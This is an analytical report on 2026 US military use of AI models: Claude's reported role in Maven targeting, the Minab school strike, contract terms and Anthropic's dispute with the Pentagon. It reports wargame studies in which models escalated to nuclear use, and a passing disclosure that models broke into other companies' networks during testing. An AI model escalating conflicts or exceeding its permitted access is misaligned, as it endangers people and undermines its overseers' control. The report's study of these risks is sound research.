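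Accounts of Claude's role differ. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said the system, which has Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and prioritise targets in real time. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

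Defense One similarly describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other components work together. Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it included any language model. The Decoder's report that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day therefore probably credits Claude with the whole system's output.

Anthropic has more to answer for if Claude ranks targets than if it only summarises reports and answers questions. Mistakes in a ranking can go straight onto a strike list, whereas an officer or another program would have to repeat a mistake in a summary or answer before it could do harm. None of these accounts connects Claude with a specific target.

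### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children; other counts reach 175. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, but the note went unread because the military's systems were not connected.

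Early accounts mostly did not blame the software. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to ordinary human failings. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images.

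In October, Bloomberg published a fuller account, relayed by EconoTimes, from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Michigan Public (2026) had reported in March that Secretary Hegseth drastically reduced the Pentagon office Congress created to prevent such accidents.

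The March and October accounts are compatible. People let a record go out of date, the software turned it into a recommendation, and other people trusted it. Researchers call this kind of misplaced trust automation bias. The evidence for it at Minab is second-hand because the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

Time pressure probably explains only part of the failure. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but intelligence staff build databases of possible targets long before a war, along with lists of buildings such as schools that must not be hit. A slower first day might not have saved the school if nobody had rechecked the old database entry. Defense One argues that the military was generating targets faster than it could check them against current imagery. A guest commentary for RUSI recommends that people exercise their judgment before the fighting,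 with full information and no time pressure. That is sensible, but at Minab the earlier judgment was out of date.

Supporters of military AI can fairly argue that good software might have prevented the strike, since computers are good at the tedious work of comparing old and new satellite images. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This may well help, but it increases the reliance on software that contributed to the staff's original mistake.

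A ban on fully autonomous weapons, the labs' most famous restriction, would not have prevented the strike at Minab. Pentagon policy already required humans to select all targets, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision there. Such a ban does not stop officers from approving a target list without checking it properly. To address that problem, a lab would have to restrict the use of its models in ordinary targeting, or at least require customers to check the results. It would then be objecting to a much larger part of what the military buys.

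### Responsibility for a killing

Critics also fear that AI makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful death. At Minab, one agency kept the outdated record, a contractor's software recommended the site, and staff passed the recommendation on, so the agency, the contractor and the staff can each blame the others. Criminal prosecution is also difficult because guilt for a war crime usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and an officer who trusted a recommendation in good faith may have intended nothing unlawful.

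Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, thinks the focus on AI puts too little blame on the military. She cites two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The military called these strikes tragic too, and it made both mistakes without a language model. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence at Minab, but argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. Both arguments can be right, because an old weakness in record-keeping does more damage when software can act on every record at once.

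The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime, even though AI's role was still unresolved. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to accountability than legal theory. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections.

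If the officials did so, voters chose a new Congress without knowing what the military had concluded about one of its deadliest mistakes in decades. That weakens the argument that elected governments should control such power. Bereaved families have even less access than Congress. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error in a February 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a young civilian. Central Command's spokesperson began the reply by citing an internal investigation.

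### Escalation in simulated crises

Another fear is that models will push a crisis towards war. Researchers study this by asking a model to play or advise a national leader, in experiments that first became well known in 2024. Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of invented countries. All five tended to escalate at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to both models and human national security experts, and found that the models were more aggressive than the experts and easily influenced by how the scenario was framed. The models in these studies are long out of date.

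Models escalated much less in a later experiment. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, let models negotiate, match an opponent's move or escalate. In the English-language scenarios, they escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then built a more demanding test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only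 the side that had the accident knew it was one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. No model selected any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely deterred the opponent, which de-escalated only 25% of the time. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit, so a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have thought it one of the safer models.

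Payne's game encouraged some of this behaviour. Each game had a winner, the countries were fictional, and in some scenarios the player was told that its opportunity might not come again. The models had no allies to consult and no fear of dying. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The experiment shows that these models can reason their way to nuclear use under pressure, and that their restraint depends on the situation. It cannot show how often a model would advise a strike in a real headquarters, or whether anyone would follow that advice.

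A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), followed in August. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the danger it faced. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

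Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

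The two rates of nuclear use, 95% of games and fewer than 2% of answers, measure different things. Payne's 95% counts every game with at least one nuclear use, and the two sides made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one. Repetition therefore explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in the models and scenarios, and from the pressure that builds over a long contest with a winner and a loser.

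The instability of the answers may be the more useful finding for military advisers. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once would not see this variation, so the simplest remedy is to ask several times with the options in a different order, as Jensen and colleagues did, and to treat disagreement as a warning. Consistency does not guarantee safety, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

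This study also has limits. Its multiple-choice questions leave out most of what diplomats do, such as sending private signals or asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, so they cannot say whether the models are more dangerous than the officers the models might advise. Both studies' results apply only to the versions tested, and labs replace their models often. The results still matter for work the military already does. If the Wall Street Journal is right that Central Command used Claude to simulate battle scenarios, an unstable model could influence a plan long before anyone considers letting it make a decision.

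### Surveillance at low cost

Models can work through huge amounts of data, which makes them useful to intelligence analysts but also reduces the labor that surveillance requires. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Surveillance used to be limited by the same shortage of people to review what was collected.

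AI models have made it far cheaper to read a whole population's messages. As a rough calculation, suppose 300 million people each write or receive 5,000 words a day. A person needs about 20 minutes to read that much, so reading everything would take 12.5 million full-time staff. If using a model costs one dollar per million tokens (the word fragments in which labs measure text), the same job costs less than $800 million a year, at about 7,000 tokens per person per day. That is about a third of what the Pentagon requested for Maven and its companion system in 2027. The real cost would depend on the model and on how the agency obtained the messages, but a large government could clearly afford it.

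The model would also produce many false positives, even at a low error rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of those people as suspicious, an agency would have to either hire enough investigators to clear three million innocent people or act on the model's output without checking it.

The government's defenders point out that the same tools help agencies find foreign spies and terrorists, and that much domestic surveillance is already illegal. A Baker McKenzie lawyer wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether the government wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance at all or simply disliked contractual restrictions. These points are reasonable, but the government's intentions can change with an administration, and the law leaves gaps. If one company refused, an agency determined to read everyone's messages could run a downloadable model such as Llama instead of Claude. The refusal might delay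 the project or make it less effective, but only Congress, the courts or the agency's superiors could forbid it.

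## The 2025 prototype contracts and what they required

Whether a lab can refuse a particular use depends largely on what it has signed. The disputes of 2026 grew out of prototype agreements that the Pentagon made with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. The Pentagon announced the agreements straight away, but most of the terms became public only on 8 September 2026, in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), after a lawsuit over the records.

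### What the public heard in 2025

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes AI and data tools across the department, signed all four agreements. OpenAI received the first in mid-June, as DefenseScoop reported, and the office announced all four on 14 July. According to CDAO (2025), the agreements were meant to speed up the department's adoption of AI for "critical national security challenges". The companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. Doug Matty, who ran the office, expected to use commercial products in warfighting as well as in intelligence and office systems.

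Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed far less. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), that day's official list of large awards, shows an initial commitment of $1,999,998 per company, about 1% of the ceiling. OpenAI had started with the same amount, so the initial commitments to the four labs totaled just under $8 million, against a combined ceiling of $800 million. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's record of the OpenAI agreement, shows that the Pentagon's commitment had grown by one dollar by the end of March 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks. The Pentagon may have paid for the new work in some other way or not yet paid for it, or the record may be incomplete.

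It was hard to tell how long the agreements would last. In its July list, the Pentagon estimated that the work would end in July 2026, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* gives July 2027 as the end date for Google's. OpenAI's end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The July list does not name xAI. The third company on it, after Anthropic and Google, is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, presumably the business through which xAI signed, because the contracting office named xAI as a winner the same day.

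The companies described their work differently. OpenAI (2025) listed cyber defence and "administrative operations", such as helping service members get health care and making sense of purchasing data. It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, mostly advertised Google's cloud computing and its tools for building agents. Anthropic gave more detail, saying it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning further trained on the department's own material, and would exchange performance data and operational feedback with the military. The Pentagon's notices used nearly the same sentence for every company, and it mentioned warfighting each time, so OpenAI's post alone would give a much milder impression of the project.

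The military already had access to commercial models before these agreements. Senior headquarters could use several of them through an army workspace, and the Pentagon's data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, had models built in. Palantir also supplied Claude on classified networks. An officer could therefore have access to the same lab's model by more than one route, under contracts with different parties and possibly different terms.

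### What the companies had to do

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained run to more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. The intended applications ranged from logistics to intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Building software was only part of the job. All four companies also agreed to:

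- give the Pentagon access to their best language models
- brief officials on how the models performed and what future ones might do
- comment on the department's plans for adopting AI
- forecast the risks that the next models might bring
- train military staff and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented scenario

Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". In return, the labs could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions, threats and the Pentagon's plans.

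This exchange probably improves the software, since engineers cannot test a model for a job they know nothing about. But it complicates the Pentagon's role in holding the labs to account. The department has the full contract and can cancel it, which gives it more power over a lab than almost anyone else. Under these terms, though, it also relies on the labs to help it decide what to buy and to warn it about what could go wrong.

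Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. She thought their forecasts had little evidence behind them and tended to focus on dangers that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. She also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The labs know their models best, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them about risks, but the independent assessment Khlaaf recommends would let it check their answers.

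Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, went further, saying the papers showed engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She thought they cast doubt on the limits that labs say they have set. The papers certainly show a close relationship, but they are weaker evidence that the labs broke their promises. Goodfriend relies partly on a passage, common to all four contracts, about refining models for areas such as "autonomous systems". That term could mean a drone that chooses its own targets, but it could equally mean a self-driving supply vehicle or a program that repairs a network by itself. A lab could agree to work on either of the last two and still refuse to help build fully autonomous weapons.

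The Pentagon later amended the contracts to expand what it was buying. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating one such expansion. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, gives its engineers a larger role. They are to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system, and can go to "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations.

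An engineer at such a headquarters might learn things that the company could never see from outside. After the strike on the school at Minab, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in it. Embedded staff could help a company learn such things, but only if they may report what they see, and secrecy rules would normally stop them from telling colleagues who lack clearance. They are also there to help the customer, which makes it awkward for them to police it. OpenAI's amendment has a section headed "System Oversight" that may deal with this, but the government blacked out all of it.

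### GenAI.mil

Most military staff encountered these companies' models through GenAI.mil, a portal for sensitive but unclassified work that opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. A pop-up on staff computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and people in at least one senior army official's office wondered whether someone was hacking them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Secretary Hegseth cleared up the confusion with a memo in which he told every member of the department to log in and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

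Use grew quickly. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June. The figure was 1.7 million at the end of August, and in late September Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Since the Secretary had told everybody to use the portal, these numbers are a better measure of its reach than of its usefulness.

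According to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), officials had planned from the start to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was joining the portal (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but military staff could not use ChatGPT or Grok there until 31 August. Typical tasks are filling in travel forms, drafting policy and handling contracts or personnel papers. OpenAI does not train its models on what staff type into the military version of ChatGPT.

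The uses that critics worry about most, targeting and intelligence analysis, mostly involve classified systems, though a model that misreads a personnel file can also harm somebody. The Pentagon has readily publicised its user numbers for the portal but has been far less willing to explain what the models do on classified networks, or on what terms.

### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act allows anyone to request records from a federal agency and to sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. Agencies may withhold some information, including properly classified material and companies' confidential business information. The Intercept requested the final, signed contracts and sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government released the contracts with redactions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

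| Term | Agreed | What the public could read by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and general purpose | June and July 2025 | Published at the time |
| Original tasks and exchange of information | June and July 2025 | Much of the text, with redactions |
| Deliverables added later | In amendments | Descriptions blacked out |
| Work on OpenAI's "Mission Models" | Signed 6 February 2026 | A text that OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft |
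| "System Oversight" at OpenAI | 27 February 2026 | The heading only |
| Google's and xAI's terms for classified networks | 2026 | Nothing released through the lawsuit |

The last row matters when comparing OpenAI with Google and xAI. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI papers it had received, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was more careful. OpenAI's section is in its agreement for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents, which may contain a similar section, a better one or none.

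Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A detailed list of the military's orders could show a rival state what the military cannot yet do, and a company has a fair interest in hiding its prices and methods from competitors. It is harder to justify withholding every word on oversight. OpenAI published a defence of its agreement the day after signing, so at least part of the subject could evidently be discussed in public.

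### "Minimal refusal rates"

One clause shows how hard it can be to establish what a contract contains, even during a court case. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document labelled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

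OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to take it out before the parties signed. The government's account changed several times:

1. A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed contract.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.
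3. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the release. He promised a full account and then stopped replying.
4. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

It had not arrived when The Intercept published its article.

A clerical mistake is quite possible. It would mean that officials answered a request that excluded drafts by sending a rejected draft that nobody had marked as one, and that a government lawyer then vouched for it. The paper of 6 February does not rule this out, because it shows that both sides agreed to a version called P00003 but not which text they had in front of them. The Intercept also has a dispute with OpenAI, which it sued over copyright in 2024, though it disclosed the suit and printed the denials.

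The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the parties had signed a version containing it on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later. Evans went further, saying OpenAI had never agreed to such language. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. Only the signed version of P00003 could show whether the parties agreed to the phrase.

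Neither side's account disputes that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. How worrying this is depends on what the model would stop refusing. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean something milder. The public version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, while an ordinary chatbot may also refuse to process documents that an intelligence analyst is entitled to read. Anthropic had openly reduced the second kind of refusal in Claude Gov.

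The clause asks for "minimal" refusals but gives no figure and does not list the requests it covers. A refusal rate alone also does not show whether the refused requests were lawful. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 requests, 50 of which are unlawful. If it refuses only those 50, its refusal rate is 5%. A model that refuses nothing has a rate of 0% and would count as the better product under the clause. A more careful clause would have required few refusals of lawful requests and specified who decides which requests are lawful.

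The wording matters most on a secret network, where a lab has to rely mainly on what it trained the model to refuse. The Pentagon is also reasonably concerned that a contractual right to any lawful use would mean little if the model declined lawful orders.

### Who could have known what

On 14 July 2025 the public could learn who had won the awards (apart from the uncertainty over xAI's name), the most the Pentagon might spend, and a one-sentence description of the awards' purpose. OpenAI had mentioned its usage policies and Anthropic had praised its own, but the public could not check whether the contracts bound the Pentagon to either company's policies. The tasks and the exchange of information became public almost 14 months later. By then the estimated completion date had passed, the military had fought a war while Claude was on its networks, and the Pentagon had rewritten the agreements.

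That delay matters more because the contracts cover more than prices and delivery dates. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that such contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Voters may not find out that a rule exists if it is a clause in a redacted contract, whereas they can read a statute before they judge the people who passed it.

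A journalist had a few more options in July 2025, such as questioning officials, searching procurement databases and filing a records request. Searches can turn up documents that are only nominally public. In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training". According to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, it committed the full $3.5 million at once, more than the Pentagon had committed under the $200 million deal. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* identified the agreement as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government and noted that viewing the official disclosure requires a government login.

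The lawsuit revealed much more than a search could, but it did not make anyone explain the contracts. Of Bovens's four questions, it helped with the one about access to information and did little for the others. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions and had no duty to. Contract text is public only because an outlet and a legal group were willing to spend time and money on the case.

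Members of Congress were better placed, at least in theory, because any of them could have asked the Pentagon for the full agreements in July 2025, and the defence committees have staff cleared to read classified terms. A year later, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking. Having already written in March, she complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" about putting AI on classified systems. The Pentagon may have briefed others in Congress behind closed doors, so her letter does not prove that nobody there had seen the contracts. A committee can subpoena documents, but a minority senator acting alone has to rely on the department's willingness to answer.

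## Anthropic's refusal and the government's response, January to March 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon grew out of a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, according to the undisputed facts Judge Rita Lin lists in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

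By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth made the negotiators' demand a general rule. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued that day, he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", or models not behaving quite as intended. Anthropic had reached nearly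 the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail and said they came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the military. Michael called the limits "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), and said the Pentagon could not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. Amodei's main objection to the Pentagon's wording was that American law permits domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out.

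### The question about Venezuela

On 3 January American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Two sources quoted in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) said the military used Claude during the operation itself. Claude's role is unclear. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but Albergotti thinks it played no meaningful role.

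Officials say that after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked an executive at Palantir, whose software gave the military access to Claude, whether the model had been used in the operation. Albergotti reports that this happened during a regular check-in between the two companies. The Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon about it. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said the question implied that Anthropic might object because "people were shot".

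Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

Both accounts could be partly true if an employee asked how the model had performed and a nervous partner took the question as a moral objection. Michael later told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but he did not describe any attempt to stop it. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the model's abilities, the law or the ethics of the raid. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use.

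Military planners had some reason to be alarmed, since a supplier that dislikes one raid might withhold its product from the next. But Anthropic also said that it works with its partners to make sure customers comply with its usage policy, which it can hardly do without asking the partners what the customers did. If the Pentagon treats such questions as disloyalty, a lab whose model runs on secret networks has almost no way to find out whether the military is following the contract.

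### The two red lines

Amodei stated Anthropic's position publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The first red line was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass surveillance at home "incompatible with democratic values". He noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record reveals little, but he warned that a powerful model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

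The second was fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable and said that nobody had yet built the guardrails such weapons would need. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

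These limits are narrow, and it is unclear exactly what the second covers. For example, a drone might pick its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off. It would probably count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, since it needs no further action from the operator, but a human is arguably still in the loop. The company and the Pentagon could disagree in good faith about whether such a drone violates the limit.

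Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published a day after Amodei's, that to its knowledge the two exceptions had not affected "a single government mission". That may be true of the military, but Albergotti recalls that in September 2025 Anthropic had already turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted to use its tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

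The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, and that the law already prohibited what Anthropic feared. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit, while Anthropic wanted one that would still apply if the law, or the Pentagon's reading of it, changed. The department's last offer did not resolve the disagreement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

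### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, also attended, and the government does not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not call the models unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk (a formal finding that its products endanger national security systems) and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

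Amodei refused on the Thursday, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors and promised to help with the transition.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

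Anthropic answered that the law Hegseth relied on, Section 3252, covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies followed the president's post anyway. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs did the same within days. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen if they remained customers.

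The formal analysis came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post, because it affected customers only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Also on 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

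The order to remove Claude followed on 6 March, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, though the court dates it 5 March. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. On 2 April, a week after Judge Lin suspended the designation, the Pentagon issued a second memo that moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that this memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

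### The Pentagon's case

The democratic argument is that the people who answer for a military operation should control the means of carrying it out. If a raid fails because a supplier withheld a tool, voters will blame the president and Congress will question the Secretary, but neither voters nor Congress can vote Amodei out. Hegseth made this argument in his announcement, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

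Officials also argued that a supplier's conditions amount to a veto. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might have to check one operation against several companies' terms. The senior official told Axios that the categories have grey areas and that settling them with Anthropic case by case would be unworkable.

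Amodei answered that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". That is a fair description of a fixed ban, which a commander can read in advance and plan around, but not of an exception that the company grants on request. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic proposed such an exception. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. An official similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Amodei had said of a hypothetical missile attack that the military could call and "we'd work it out". Anthropic called that story "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. If Michael's version of the December meeting is right, Anthropic's attempt to be flexible would have given it the operational role that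 the Pentagon objected to. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any such role apart from its usage policy.

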